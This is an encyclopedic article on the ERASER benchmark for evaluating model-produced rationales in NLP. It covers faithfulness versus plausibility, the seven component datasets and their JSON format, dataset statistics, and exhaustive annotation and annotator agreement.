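# The ERASER benchmark and shared datasets of annotated rationales in NLP

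## What ERASER is and what counts as a rationale

ERASER (Evaluating Rationales And Simple English Reasoning) is a benchmark for natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds computer systems to work with human language. It gives researchers a fixed set of tasks and scores for comparing their systems. Most NLP benchmarks reward a system only for the right answer, but ERASER also evaluates the passages of text that the system offers in support of its answer. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) put seven datasets into one format, each with supporting passages that people had marked by hand, and proposed scores for the passages that models pick out.

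Take a short film review:

> The film opens in a fishing village in 1952. The photography is handsome, but **the pacing is miserable** and **the ending makes no sense**.

The task here is classification, which means choosing one answer from a fixed list, in this case positive or negative. The right answer for a text is called its label, and this review's label is negative. A model receives the review as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each answer, say 0.93 for negative and 0.07 for positive. The probability of the answer it picks is its confidence. The words in bold are a rationale, a subset of the text that supports the answer. A person can give a rationale by highlighting words, and many models can produce one too.

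DeYoung and colleagues define a rationale as text that is sufficient for reaching the answer, even if it doesn't contain all the evidence. If a negative review complains about both the pacing and the ending, "The pacing is miserable" would qualify on its own. This makes it hard to penalize a model for omitting evidence.

### Origin and aims

Jay DeYoung, Sarthak Jain, Eric Lehman and Byron Wallace of Northeastern University created the benchmark with Nazneen Fatema Rajani, Caiming Xiong and Richard Socher of Salesforce Research. The *ERASER* preprint came out on 8 November 2019, and the final version appeared at the July 2020 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

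Several groups were building models that could show the grounds for their predictions, but each group used its own datasets and measures, so it was hard to tell whether a new method beat an old one. ERASER was meant to fix this. According to Salesforce's *ERASER* announcement, part of the problem was that "interpretability" meant different things in different tasks.

Two benchmarks of general language understanding set the pattern for a remedy. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) gathered nine existing tasks, kept some of the test data private, and ranked systems on a public leaderboard by their average score. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) reported a GLUE score of 80.5, 7.7 points above the previous best, for a neural network of the same name that first learns to fill in hidden words from the context on both sides and is then trained further on the task at hand. By July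 2019 the top system scored 88.4, above the 87.1 estimated for non-expert humans, and *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) responded with eight tasks chosen for their difficulty.

DeYoung and colleagues hoped that a common collection would help interpretability in the same way, and two of SuperGLUE's question-answering tasks, BoolQ and MultiRC, reappear in ERASER. But instead of copying the ranking, they call their leaderboard a "results board" and give no score priority over the others. They also released the test sets publicly, partly because they considered the choice of scores unsettled. That seems honest given how little anyone knew about the scores in 2019, but it leaves ERASER without an overall winner and lets researchers favour the scores on which their own method looks good.

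### Plausibility and faithfulness

A rationale can be good in two different ways. Plausibility is how well it agrees with what people consider good support for the answer. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model relied on for its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that many researchers conflate the two, and that most do not say which one they mean to achieve.

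In the fishing village example, suppose the model was trained on a collection in which dozens of reviewers had panned one film about a village, so the word "village" now pushes its predictions towards negative. Removing "the pacing is miserable" from the review leaves the model's confidence at 0.93, while removing "village" lowers it to 0.55. Suppose also that a second program, trained to imitate human highlighting, presents "the pacing is miserable" as the model's rationale. Readers will find this persuasive, but the phrase played no part in the prediction. The rationale "village" would look absurd to anyone who has read the review, but it would be faithful, and more useful to an engineer because it exposes an accident in the training data.

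Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that persuade people without being faithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that someone will reoffend and assumes the accompanying explanation gives the model's actual reasons. They also argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by inspecting it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

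Checking whether users make better decisions doesn't show whether highlights reflect how the model reached its answer, either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights accompany right answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached them.

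So agreement with human marks, which ERASER measures by overlap, can only be evidence of plausibility. To measure faithfulness, ERASER deletes words and records how far the model's confidence falls, roughly as in the village case. DeYoung and colleagues say that how to measure faithfulness is an open question, and they cite Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to treat it as a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg reason that an explanation only approximates the model and so loses information, which means that a determined critic will always find some input on which it fails. It would be more useful to know whether a method is faithful enough for a given task or kind of input.

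### Rationales before ERASER

The human highlights in ERASER descend from work with a different purpose. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, wanted classifiers to learn from fewer examples. A classifier needs many reviews to learn which of the hundreds of words in a review account for its label, but an annotator who has just read the review can point them out.

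Annotators of the movie reviews were told to highlight words and phrases that would tell someone to see the film or not to see it, with "Don't go see this movie" as one example. They were also told not to go out of their way to mark everything. One author annotated 1,800 reviews, marking an average of about 8.5 rationales in each.

To use these marks, Zaidan and colleagues made copies of each review with one rationale deleted, and trained the classifier to be less sure of the label on the copy than on the original. The classifier was a support vector machine, which here gives every word a weight and adds the weights up. For a positive review x and a copy v, the extra requirement was

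w·x − w·v ≥ μ

where w is the list of weights and μ is the gap they asked for; the learner could miss it at a price. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy on held-out reviews rose from 88.5% to 92.2%, and marks on only half of the training reviews already gave 91.7%. Marking roughly doubled the time per review for three of the four annotators whom they timed.

They also trained a classifier on only the rationales, and it did worse than one trained on the reviews with the rationales removed. The highlights held strong evidence, but a classifier could find a good deal more in the rest of the text. *Modeling Annotators* (Zaidan and Eisner, 2008) followed up with a statistical model of how annotators choose what to mark. DeYoung and colleagues cite this later paper for their film reviews.

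By 2016 the word had moved from the annotator to the model. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built a network that learns to extract rationales without ever seeing human ones. They required a rationale to be short and sufficient, meaning that the selected words alone should lead to nearly the same prediction as the whole text. One part of the network, the generator, picks words, and another, the encoder, predicts from those words alone. This design is known as hard selection. Training adjusts both parts together to minimise the expected value of

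‖enc(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁‖z‖ + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

where x is the text, y the correct rating, and z a row of ones and zeros that records which words the generator picked. The squared term penalises wrong predictions from the selected words. The λ₁ term penalises long selections, and the λ₂ term scattered ones. Lei and colleagues tried this on beer reviews in which people had noted what each sentence was about. Of the words that the network selected for a beer's appearance, 96.3% came from sentences about appearance, against 80.6% for a model based on attention (explained below) and 38.3% for a support vector machine.

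Requiring a rationale to be short and sufficient is too weak. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) shows why with a toy case in which the generator picks the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. The selection is one word long, and the encoder can recover the label from its position, so both conditions hold. But the selection explains nothing, and all the real evidence is in the words the generator left out.

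Their remedy was a condition on those leftover words, which they named comprehensiveness. Write X for the text, R for the rationale, Rᶜ for the rest of the text and Y for the label. Then

- sufficiency: p(Y | R) = p(Y | X)
- comprehensiveness: H(Y | Rᶜ) ≥ H(Y | R) + h

where H is entropy, a measure of the remaining uncertainty about the label, and h is a fixed margin. To enforce the second condition, Yu and colleagues added a third network that tries to predict the label from the leftover words, and they trained the generator to make it fail. ERASER's two faithfulness scores take their names from these conditions, and the idea of deleting a rationale and looking for lower confidence goes back to the contrast copies of 2007. The scores themselves concern the confidence of one trained model, whereas the conditions concern how much information about the label the words contain.

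The toy case is plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, trained a separate classifier to guess a model's decision from the pattern of selected positions, without seeing the words. It was right 69.1% of the time for the 2016 design on film reviews, compared with 50% by chance. They grant that this does not prove that the model exploits positions, but it does mean that the design does not rule this out.

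In the same paper, Jacovi and Goldberg argue for replacing the word "rationale" with "highlight". They say NLP uses "rationale" because highlights began as people's justifications of their own labels, and that the word now has several meanings. Their stronger objection is that "rationalisation" attributes a human intention to the selection, which may not fit the model. They give the invented review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose the selector classifies this review as negative because of the word "Iran" but, having learned to imitate human highlighting, passes only "disappointed" to the predictor, which then outputs "negative". A reader who takes "disappointed" as the reason for the label would be wrong, even though it was the only word the predictor received.

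The objection seems sound, but "rationale" is still in use, partly because it is in ERASER's full name. Both words refer to a subset of the input text. Neither covers explanations that people write in their own words, although some papers call those rationales too.

### Attention, gradients and LIME

A model that doesn't select words can still yield a rationale through soft scoring, which gives every token a numerical importance score. The highest-scoring tokens then serve as the rationale. ERASER's first results compare three ways to compute these scores.

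Attention is a component of many neural networks that computes a weight for each part of the input and draws more heavily on the parts with high weights. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) devised it in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* so that a translation system could search the source sentence for the words relevant to the next word of the translation. When ERASER appeared, researchers disagreed about whether these weights, which look like a ready-made rationale, actually are one. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019), who also co-wrote the ERASER paper, found that the weights correlate only weakly with other measures of importance, and that quite different weights can leave a prediction almost unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* that this experiment had separated the weights from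 the network that computes them. DeYoung and colleagues also doubt that the weights are a rationale, and suggest this is likely because the network has already mixed information from neighbouring words into each token by the time attention applies its weights.

Gradients measure how much the model's output would change if the numbers that represent a token changed very slightly. Their meaning is clear, though they sometimes pick out strange words.

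LIME works without access to a model's internals. It repeatedly removes random words from a text, records the model's prediction each time, and fits a simple weighted sum that approximates the model's behaviour on similar texts. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) tried it on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism and got 94% of unseen messages right. The words LIME highlighted included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier's accuracy did not reveal that it relied on such words.

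## The seven datasets and their common format

DeYoung and colleagues built ERASER from seven existing datasets, taking the texts, the labels and most of the human-marked rationales from earlier projects. Members of the ERASER team had worked on two of these projects. Lehman, DeYoung and Wallace had co-written the Evidence Inference paper, and Rajani, Xiong and Socher had co-written the CoS-E paper. The original teams collected rationales for different purposes, such as training a classifier or checking that a reading test was hard enough, and those purposes still affect what the rationales contain.

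An instance is one example for the model to classify, usually a document, a question about it and the correct label. Several instances can share a document. Researchers divide the instances into three splits: a training set that the model learns from, a validation set for choosing between versions of the model, and a test set for the final scores.

### Evidence Inference

The longest documents in ERASER are full articles about randomised controlled trials, medical experiments that assign patients to treatments by chance. Each instance includes a treatment, something to compare it with, and an outcome. The task is to predict whether the article reports that the treatment significantly increased the outcome, significantly decreased it, or had no significant effect.

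In an invented example, the prompt is how zinc lozenges affected the length of a cold compared with a placebo. The trial's results include the sentence "Colds lasted 6.8 days with zinc and 7.1 days with placebo (p = 0.52)." That sentence is the rationale, and the label is "no significant effect".

*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets with human explanations, lists this dataset's annotators as experts. Most of the other datasets in ERASER relied on crowd workers. The experts could mark passages of any length, and the marked passages average 39 tokens, about one long sentence. A prompt in the training set has 1.3 marked passages on average, so the rationale comes to about 50 tokens in an article of about 4,760. Lehman and colleagues used the marked passages to train a two-stage system that first finds the sentences reporting the result and then predicts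 the answer from them.

The conversion to ERASER changed little. Some marks came without a position in the article, and DeYoung and colleagues deleted any prompt that had no mark they could locate. ERASER has 9,889 prompts, and Wiegreffe and Marasović list 10,137 for the original release, so the conversion probably removed about 250.

### BoolQ

BoolQ consists of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages. An invented example is "Do any penguins live north of the equator?" In the original dataset, a model reads the question and one passage that answers it. In ERASER, the model gets the whole article, which averages 3,583 tokens, and has to find that passage, which serves as the rationale.

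These rationales are by far the longest in the benchmark, averaging 110 tokens, and each training question has exactly one. For the penguin question, the rationale would be a full paragraph on where penguins live, even though one sentence about the Galápagos penguin would answer it. The passages were originally meant to give the model something to read, so it isn't surprising that they contain more than the answer needs. Wiegreffe and Marasović's list of highlight datasets covers BoolQ only through the 199 documents that crowd workers re-annotated for ERASER.

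The original dataset recorded neither the full articles nor the dates on which its creators had collected them, so DeYoung and colleagues had to locate each passage in its article themselves. They downloaded a Wikipedia archive from 20 December 2018 and used the program FuzzyWuzzy to find the stretch of text closest to each passage. They measured closeness with the Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another, rescaled so that identical texts score 100. If the best match scored below 90, they dropped the question. Correcting a date in a passage would not lower the score that far, but rewriting the paragraph would, so questions about heavily edited articles are more likely to be missing.

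BoolQ is also the only dataset whose splits share documents. ERASER uses BoolQ's official validation set as its test set and divides the original training questions into new training and validation sets. Some articles appeared in both of the original sets, and DeYoung and colleagues kept this overlap. A model may therefore be tested on an article it was trained on, although no question appears twice.

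### Movie Reviews

The film reviews come with annotations that Zaidan and colleagues collected to help a classifier learn from fewer examples. Unlike the annotations in most of the other datasets, these are spans that can start and end anywhere in a sentence. For example, Wiegreffe and Marasović cite a review that calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous", and that phrase alone could serve as the rationale.

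The marked spans in the training reviews average 7.7 tokens in length and cover about 9% of the text. The original dataset came in ten equal parts, or folds. ERASER uses the first eight for training, the ninth for validation and the tenth for testing. DeYoung and colleagues had new annotators mark the tenth fold.

### FEVER

FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification) is a fact-checking dataset. The model receives a claim and decides whether a source text supports or refutes it. If the claim is "The Eiffel Tower opened in the twentieth century" and the source text contains the sentence "The tower opened to the public in 1889", the label is "refuted" and that sentence is the rationale. Crowd workers marked whole sentences as evidence. A claim in the training set has 1.5 marked passages on average, each about 31 tokens long.

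In the original task, a system has to search a large collection of texts for evidence before judging the claim, so the marked sentences were also used to check the search results. ERASER gives the model the right document from the start, which removes most of this difficulty.

DeYoung and colleagues changed FEVER more than any other dataset except perhaps BoolQ. The original has a third label, "not enough information", for claims that the texts neither support nor refute. ERASER omits these claims, presumably because an annotator can't highlight evidence that doesn't exist. It also omits every claim with support in more than one document. It omits the original test set because publishing that set's evidence would have spoiled the search part of the original task. Wiegreffe and Marasović count about 136,000 FEVER claims with marked sentences, and ERASER has 110,190.

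DeYoung and colleagues made new splits that share no documents, using an algorithm that finds groups of connected items. The 97,957 training claims refer to only 2,915 documents, about 34 claims per document, so dividing the claims at random would have put most test articles in training too. They also made sure the validation set contained the articles behind the FEVER symmetric dataset, which other researchers had built to study bias in fact-checking models.

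### MultiRC

MultiRC (Multi-Sentence Reading Comprehension) is a reading test in which each question comes with a paragraph and several candidate answers, any number of which can be right. According to the dataset's Hugging Face page, *Eraser MultiRC (Multi-Sentence Reading Comprehension)*, the paragraphs come from seven domains, including news, fiction and historical text, and a right answer doesn't have to appear word for word in the paragraph. One passage begins with a man called Allan, who sits down at his desk and takes paper and an inkpot out of a drawer. The question asks for objects in or on the desk, and one candidate answer, "Eraser", is labeled False.

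Crowd workers marked the sentences on which each MultiRC question depends. Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that MultiRC's creators collected these marks to check that every question requires reasoning over several sentences, not to explain the answers. MultiRC's training instances in ERASER have 2.3 marked sentences on average.

DeYoung and colleagues made each candidate answer a separate instance, labeled True or False. The rationale is marked for each question, so all of a question's candidates receive the same one, whether they are right or wrong. This works reasonably well for "Eraser", because a reader rejects that answer after seeing what the desk does contain. But a model could match the human marks perfectly without using the candidate answer. A match would therefore be good evidence that the model had found the relevant part of the paragraph, but no evidence about why it accepted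 one answer and rejected another.

As with BoolQ, the original validation set became ERASER's public test set.

### CoS-E

CoS-E (Commonsense Explanations) adds explanations to an existing set of multiple-choice questions that require everyday knowledge. An invented example is "Where would you look for a spare button?", with the choices sewing box, oven, river, library and mailbox. Crowd workers highlighted the words in the question that supported the right answer, perhaps "spare button" here. They also wrote an explanation in their own words, which ERASER leaves out. Rajani and colleagues had used these written explanations to train a language model to generate explanations, in order to improve accuracy on the questions.

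The highlights fit ERASER's definition of a rationale less well than the other annotations. The question doesn't include the fact that people keep buttons in sewing boxes. The reader has to know this already, and the highlighted words are only a reminder of what to think about. Wiegreffe and Marasović consider free-text explanations useful for this kind of task, where the explanation must contain information from outside the input.

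CoS-E also has no separate document. DeYoung and colleagues joined the question and its answers into one text, averaging 28 tokens, and treated the task as a choice among five classes. They deleted questions that had no highlight or whose highlight they could not match to the text automatically. This left 10,917 questions, 45 fewer than Wiegreffe and Marasović list for the later of CoS-E's two releases. They drew all three of ERASER's splits from the original training and validation questions.

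The task in the seventh dataset, e-SNLI, is to decide whether a first sentence entails a second, contradicts it, or does neither. The annotators highlighted individual words in the two sentences.

### The format, field by field

In the released files, each dataset has a folder of documents and one file per split. Every line of a split file is a record for one instance, written in JSON, a common notation for data with named fields. The code that Hugging Face wrote to load ERASER's version of MultiRC uses the following fields:

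- `annotation_id` identifies the instance. For the film reviews it is also the name of the file that contains the review, as the code for Hugging Face's *movie rationales* makes clear.
- `query` is the question, claim or prompt. In MultiRC it includes the candidate answer.
- `classification` is the label, such as True or False in MultiRC and POS or NEG in the film reviews.
- `evidences` is the human rationale, stored as a list of lists of passages. Each passage has its wording (`text`), the name of the document that it comes from (`docid`), and its start and end positions, counted in tokens.

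These positions are useful only if everyone divides the text in the same way. DeYoung and colleagues therefore split all seven datasets into tokens with the program spaCy, using a biomedical version for the clinical trials. They also used spaCy to find sentence boundaries in every dataset except CoS-E and e-SNLI, whose texts are very short.

In the original dataset, for example, the instance about Allan's desk consists of a paragraph, a question, a set of candidate answers and the sentence marks. In ERASER, the paragraph becomes a file in the documents folder, with each sentence on its own line and spaces around the punctuation. Its first sentence is "Allan sat down at his desk and pulled the chair in close ." and has 13 tokens, including the full stop.

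The question and the candidate answer go into `query`, separated by two vertical bars, as in "Name few objects said to be in or on Allan 's desk || Eraser". The `classification` field is False. The marked sentences go into `evidences`, each with its text, document and position. The opening sentence is marked and occupies the document's first 13 tokens, and the next marked sentence, about the drawer, starts at the fourteenth. If "a piece of paper" were another candidate, it would get a second record with the same document and evidence, but a different ending to the query and the label True.

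Other datasets use the fields a little differently. A film review doesn't need a question, and Hugging Face's code for the reviews never reads the `query` field. In e-SNLI the two sentences are separate documents and a rationale can include words from both, so `docid` is needed to show which sentence each word comes from.

Hugging Face's own simplified versions of the film reviews and MultiRC keep the text of the marked passages but drop their positions. If a reviewer writes "a mess" twice and the annotator marked only the second occurrence, the simplified version doesn't show which one was marked. Token-by-token comparisons of rationales should therefore start from the original files.

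### How large the datasets are

The table gives the number of instances in each split and the average document length. For the training set, it also gives the share of the text that people marked and the average length of a marked passage. All the numbers come from DeYoung and colleagues.

| Dataset | Instances (training / validation / test) | Tokens per document | Share of text marked | Tokens per marked passage |
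|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 7,958 / 972 / 959 | 4,761 | 1.3% | 39.3 |
| BoolQ | 6,363 / 1,491 / 2,817 | 3,583 | 6.6% | 110.2 |
| Movie Reviews | 1,600 / 200 / 200 | 774 | 9.4% | 7.7 |
| FEVER | 97,957 / 6,122 / 6,111 | 327 | 20.0% | 31.3 |
| MultiRC | 24,029 / 3,214 / 4,848 | 303 | 17.4% | 21.5 |
| CoS-E | 8,733 / 1,092 / 1,092 | 28 | 26.6% | 7.4 |
| e-SNLI | 549,309 / 9,823 / 9,807 | 16 | 27.3% | 1.8 |

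The overview in the ERASER paper lists the e-SNLI training set as 911,938, but that number counts documents, and each sentence pair consists of two. The total is less than twice the number of pairs, presumably because some sentences occur in several pairs. The 16 tokens in the table are also the length of one sentence, so the input for each decision is about twice as long.

The share of marked text in BoolQ is 6.6%, whereas dividing the length of the rationale by the average document length would give 3.1%. DeYoung and colleagues probably calculated the share for each document and then averaged the results. A 110-token passage takes up a large part of a short article, which would raise the average.

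Hugging Face lists 199 film reviews in the test set, one fewer than the paper does.

The nearly 569,000 pairs in e-SNLI make up about three quarters of all the instances in ERASER, while the film reviews make up less than 0.3%. A pooled score would mostly reflect e-SNLI, so it makes more sense to look at each dataset separately.

Counting instances can also make a dataset look more varied than it is. MultiRC's 4,848 test instances come from 83 paragraphs, or about 58 per paragraph, and all the candidate answers to a question share one set of rationale marks. If a model handles one paragraph badly, it can therefore get dozens of instances wrong. A small difference between two models on this test set may result from a few paragraphs, so I would trust it less than the same difference on FEVER, whose 6,111 test claims draw on 614 documents.

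The share of marked text also affects how scores compare across datasets. A token picked at random has about a one in four chance of being marked in e-SNLI, but only about one in 75 in Evidence Inference. The same overlap with the human marks is therefore much harder to achieve in Evidence Inference.

### One word for several kinds of evidence

The shared format lets researchers run one scoring program on all seven datasets. It doesn't make the contents of the `evidences` field alike.

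One difference between the datasets is whether the marks depend on the answer. In the film reviews they do, because an annotator marks the complaints in a negative review and skips the praise, so the rationale argues for one label against the other. In BoolQ, the rationale is the passage that deals with the question, and a good search engine might find it without working out whether the answer is yes or no. In MultiRC, the marks are identical for right and wrong answers. High agreement with the human marks on BoolQ or MultiRC is therefore mostly evidence that a model can find relevant text, while on the film reviews it is evidence that the model separates praise from criticism roughly as a person would.

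The rationales also differ in how much the reader has to infer. The sentence about zinc lozenges states the result outright, and a little arithmetic with the date in the FEVER example refutes the claim. In MultiRC, the reader has to combine sentences. The highlighted words in a CoS-E question don't contain the answer. ERASER's definition of a rationale as text sufficient for reaching the answer therefore suits the clinical trials and the fact-checking claims better than the common-sense questions.

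The length of a rationale depends partly on annotation conventions. Rationales in FEVER and MultiRC are whole sentences, and those in BoolQ are longer passages. A whole sentence counts as evidence even if only one date in it is decisive, so a model that picked out only that date might have the better explanation and still agree poorly with the human marks. In the film reviews and CoS-E, by contrast, a model that always selects full sentences will include many words that nobody marked. DeYoung and colleagues found no ready-made model that adapted easily to such different documents and rationales, and hoped the benchmark would encourage people to build one.

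The instructions to annotators also vary. Wiegreffe and Marasović report that the creators of highlight datasets usually summarise their instructions instead of printing them in full. Some asked for words that "justify" or "determine" the label, and others for words that were "useful" or "relevant". These requests aren't equivalent, because a mention of the director's earlier flops may be relevant to a negative review without determining its label. With only a summary, it is hard to know whether a difference between a model's highlights and the annotators' concerns the evidence or what the annotators were supposed to mark.

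For these reasons, an average over the seven datasets would be difficult to interpret, even if each dataset had the same weight. A method could raise its average by getting better at finding relevant paragraphs without improving on the film reviews. Results for individual datasets are more informative, provided the reader knows what people marked in each.

### Languages and tasks

All seven datasets are in English, as was typical of the field. Of the 65 datasets in their review, Wiegreffe and Marasović knew of only one that wasn't entirely in English, a set of highlights for machine translation. DeYoung and colleagues name rationales in other languages as future work. Results on ERASER give little indication of how a method would do in other kinds of languages, such as those that mark grammatical relations with word endings or write words without spaces.

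Every task is a form of classification, as DeYoung and colleagues also point out. BoolQ, FEVER, MultiRC and the film reviews have two labels each, Evidence Inference and e-SNLI have three, and CoS-E has five choices that change with every question. ERASER contains no translation, summarisation or questions that a model answers in its own words. The faithfulness scores rely on this restriction because they track the model's confidence in a single label, which a written answer does not have.

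Apart from the sentence pairs in e-SNLI, the evidence for each example in ERASER comes from a single text. FEVER originally included claims that a reader could check only by combining documents, but DeYoung and colleagues removed these, among others. The benchmark therefore doesn't test the harder problem faced by a fact-checker or a doctor who compares several reports.

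## Exhaustive annotation and agreement between annotators

Because a rationale in ERASER need not contain all the evidence, a model can lose points for correctly selecting words that the annotator left out. Suppose a review reads "Great songs and a great cast", and an annotator highlights only the first "great", which is enough to justify the label "positive". If a model highlights both occurrences, its recall (the share of the human-marked words that it found) is 100%, but its precision (the share of its selected words that the human also marked) is 50%.

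Exhaustive annotation, in which people mark all the supporting evidence, avoids this problem. The guidelines for the original film annotations did not require it and allowed annotators to skim plot summaries.

Annotators following such guidelines varied widely in how much they marked. Among the four that Zaidan and colleagues compared, the least thorough marked 5.0 passages per review and the most thorough 11.4. The most thorough annotator marked at least part of 80% of the least thorough one's passages, but the least thorough marked only 40% of the most thorough one's. If the least thorough annotator's marks were the reference, more than half of the passages chosen by a model that exactly matched the most thorough annotator would therefore count as wrong. Yet other annotators had also chosen most of these extra passages, since at least one of the other three had marked 76% of everything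 the most thorough annotator marked.

### Valid rationales and testable ones

Wiegreffe and Marasović use the example of a repeated "great" to argue that a rationale can be valid without being exhaustive, but that researchers need exhaustive human annotations to test plausibility and faithfulness together. If a model's rationale includes only one "great", deleting it may leave the model's confidence unchanged because the other is still there, and the deleted word would wrongly appear not to matter. The model therefore has to select all the evidence for the deletion test to be informative. But if the human annotation marks only one "great", the second one the model selects counts as an error and lowers its plausibility score.

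They also warn against treating exhaustiveness as a general requirement for good explanations, since its purpose is to make measurement easier. *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark for questions about long documents, makes a similar distinction. Its reviewers checked 150 model outputs for evidence missing from the human annotations. They counted a page as a true omission only if the answer depended on it, and classed pages that offered further support as "duplicate evidence". In 50 outputs from one of the three models, they found no true omissions and three duplicates. This suggests that the annotations are sufficient, but a model that found one of those duplicates would still lose precision under a simple overlap score.

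### The annotations that ERASER commissioned

DeYoung and colleagues paid people to mark all the evidence in parts of three datasets. For the film reviews, they hired two fluent English speakers through the freelance platform Upwork to annotate the 200 test reviews. The annotators earned $8.50 an hour and spent about five minutes on each review. DeYoung and colleagues compared six documents from each annotator with annotations they had made themselves.

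The clinical trial articles required more expertise, so four medical professionals, also from Upwork, annotated 125 of them after a pilot of three. Only one person annotated each article, which took about 31 minutes and cost about $13. At that rate, annotating all 2,411 articles in the dataset would have taken roughly 1,250 hours and cost about $31,000, which is probably why the team annotated only a subset.

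For BoolQ, three crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk annotated each of 199 articles. Workers received $1.50 per article and took 21 minutes on average, so they earned about $4.30 an hour. DeYoung and colleagues had expected the task to be quicker and say the low pay was unintended. The articles were 800 to 1,500 tokens long, less than half the BoolQ average, so results on this subset may not carry over to longer articles.

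In the validation data, exhaustive annotations mark 19.1% of the text in film reviews, compared with 7.45% for ordinary annotations. In trial reports, they mark 4.47%, compared with 1.38%. The exhaustively annotated reviews have more marked passages (about 12 per review instead of 8), and the passages are longer (12.8 tokens instead of 6.6). In the trial reports, the passages are slightly shorter, but there are 5 per prompt instead of 1.3, which makes sense if an article reports the same result in several places, such as the abstract and the results section.

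The film comparison is inexact because the two sets contain different reviews, 150 in one and 50 in the other, and were marked by different people. The gap is still large enough to matter. If all the ordinary marks fell inside the exhaustive ones, a model that found every piece of evidence in a review would have a precision of only about 39% against the ordinary marks. For trial reports, the figure would be about 31%.

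The training reviews are still marked more sparsely than the test reviews, so a model that learns to imitate the training marks closely will mark too little on the test set and lose recall. This affects models trained on human rationales more than those that learn from labels alone.

### How far annotators agree

DeYoung and colleagues report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

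κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of tokens on which two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each marked as many tokens as they actually did, but at random. The correction matters because most tokens in a document are unmarked. If two people each mark 10% of a text at random, they will agree on 82% of the tokens (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), almost all of them tokens that neither marked. If they agree on 95%, kappa is (0.95 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.72. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

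| Dataset | Kappa | Documents | What was compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 0.854 | 24 | ERASER team's marks with existing marks |
| e-SNLI | 0.743 | 9,807 | each of three annotators with their majority |
| MultiRC | 0.728 | 99 | ERASER team's marks with existing marks |
| Movie Reviews | 0.712 | 96 | each of two annotators with their majority |
| CoS-E | 0.619 | 100 | ERASER team's marks with existing marks |
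| BoolQ | 0.618 | 199 | each of three annotators with their majority |
| Evidence Inference | none | none | one annotator per article |

DeYoung and colleagues describe the agreement as substantial or better throughout, but some of the evidence is limited. The highest figure, for FEVER, comes from 24 of the dataset's 4,099 documents. FEVER's rationales are also whole sentences, so two people who choose the same sentence agree on all of its 30 or so tokens, whereas annotators who highlight single words have many more chances to differ. For Evidence Inference, the team expected high agreement because the annotators were experts, but did not test this.

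Comparing annotators with a majority vote also inflates their scores, because each annotator's own vote counts toward the majority. With only two annotators, a majority presumably means that both marked the word. That would explain why the film annotators have a recall of 0.989, since neither could miss a word that both had marked. Their precision of 0.693 is more informative. It means that, on average, about three in ten of the words one annotator marked were not marked by the other, even though both were supposed to mark all the evidence.

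Later work on e-SNLI suggests that agreement also depends on which annotators work together and what instructions they follow. For *LiTEx* (2025), two annotators re-highlighted 201 e-SNLI sentence pairs after being given the label and a written explanation. The overlap between their highlights, the number of words both marked divided by the number either marked, was 0.889. Their overlap with the original highlights was 0.659 and 0.712. High agreement within one team therefore doesn't guarantee that another team would highlight the same words.

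### Which datasets are already exhaustive

DeYoung and colleagues did not commission new annotations for FEVER, MultiRC, CoS-E or e-SNLI because they considered the existing ones more or less exhaustive. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, also expect e-SNLI to be exhaustive, but not FEVER, whose marked sentences may leave out relevant information. Wiegreffe and Marasović, however, argue that e-SNLI isn't exhaustive.

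*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) had already measured how much evidence its annotators missed. For 1% of the claims, expert annotators with no time limit searched all of Wikipedia for every sentence that could serve as evidence. Ordinary annotators, advised to spend no more than two or three minutes on a claim, had found 72.4% of this evidence, and 95.4% of what they marked was correct. Most of the worst cases were claims with abundant evidence. For "Akshay Kumar is an actor", an expert added 34 sentences, mostly about the films he had appeared in.

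These figures support Carton and colleagues, although they don't apply exactly to ERASER, because it gives the model a single document and some of the missing evidence will have been in others. But several sentences in an article about an actor could easily support that claim, so there is little reason to assume that the marks within a document are complete.

Whether the annotations in e-SNLI are exhaustive depends on the label. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) required explanations of entailment to cover every part of the second sentence that was not already in the first. For the other two labels, they encouraged annotators to give all the reasons but accepted one, and for neutral pairs they allowed highlights only in the second sentence. Wiegreffe and Marasović are therefore right about contradictions and neutral pairs. Entailment pairs should come closer to being exhaustive,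 although Camburu and colleagues found that annotators often gave only one of the required points.

Wiegreffe and Marasović conclude that researchers should not judge exhaustiveness from general descriptions of how a dataset was created. The case of MultiRC supports this conclusion, because Carton and colleagues list it as exhaustive when they describe their data but as non-exhaustive when they discuss their results.

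### Adding the missing evidence later

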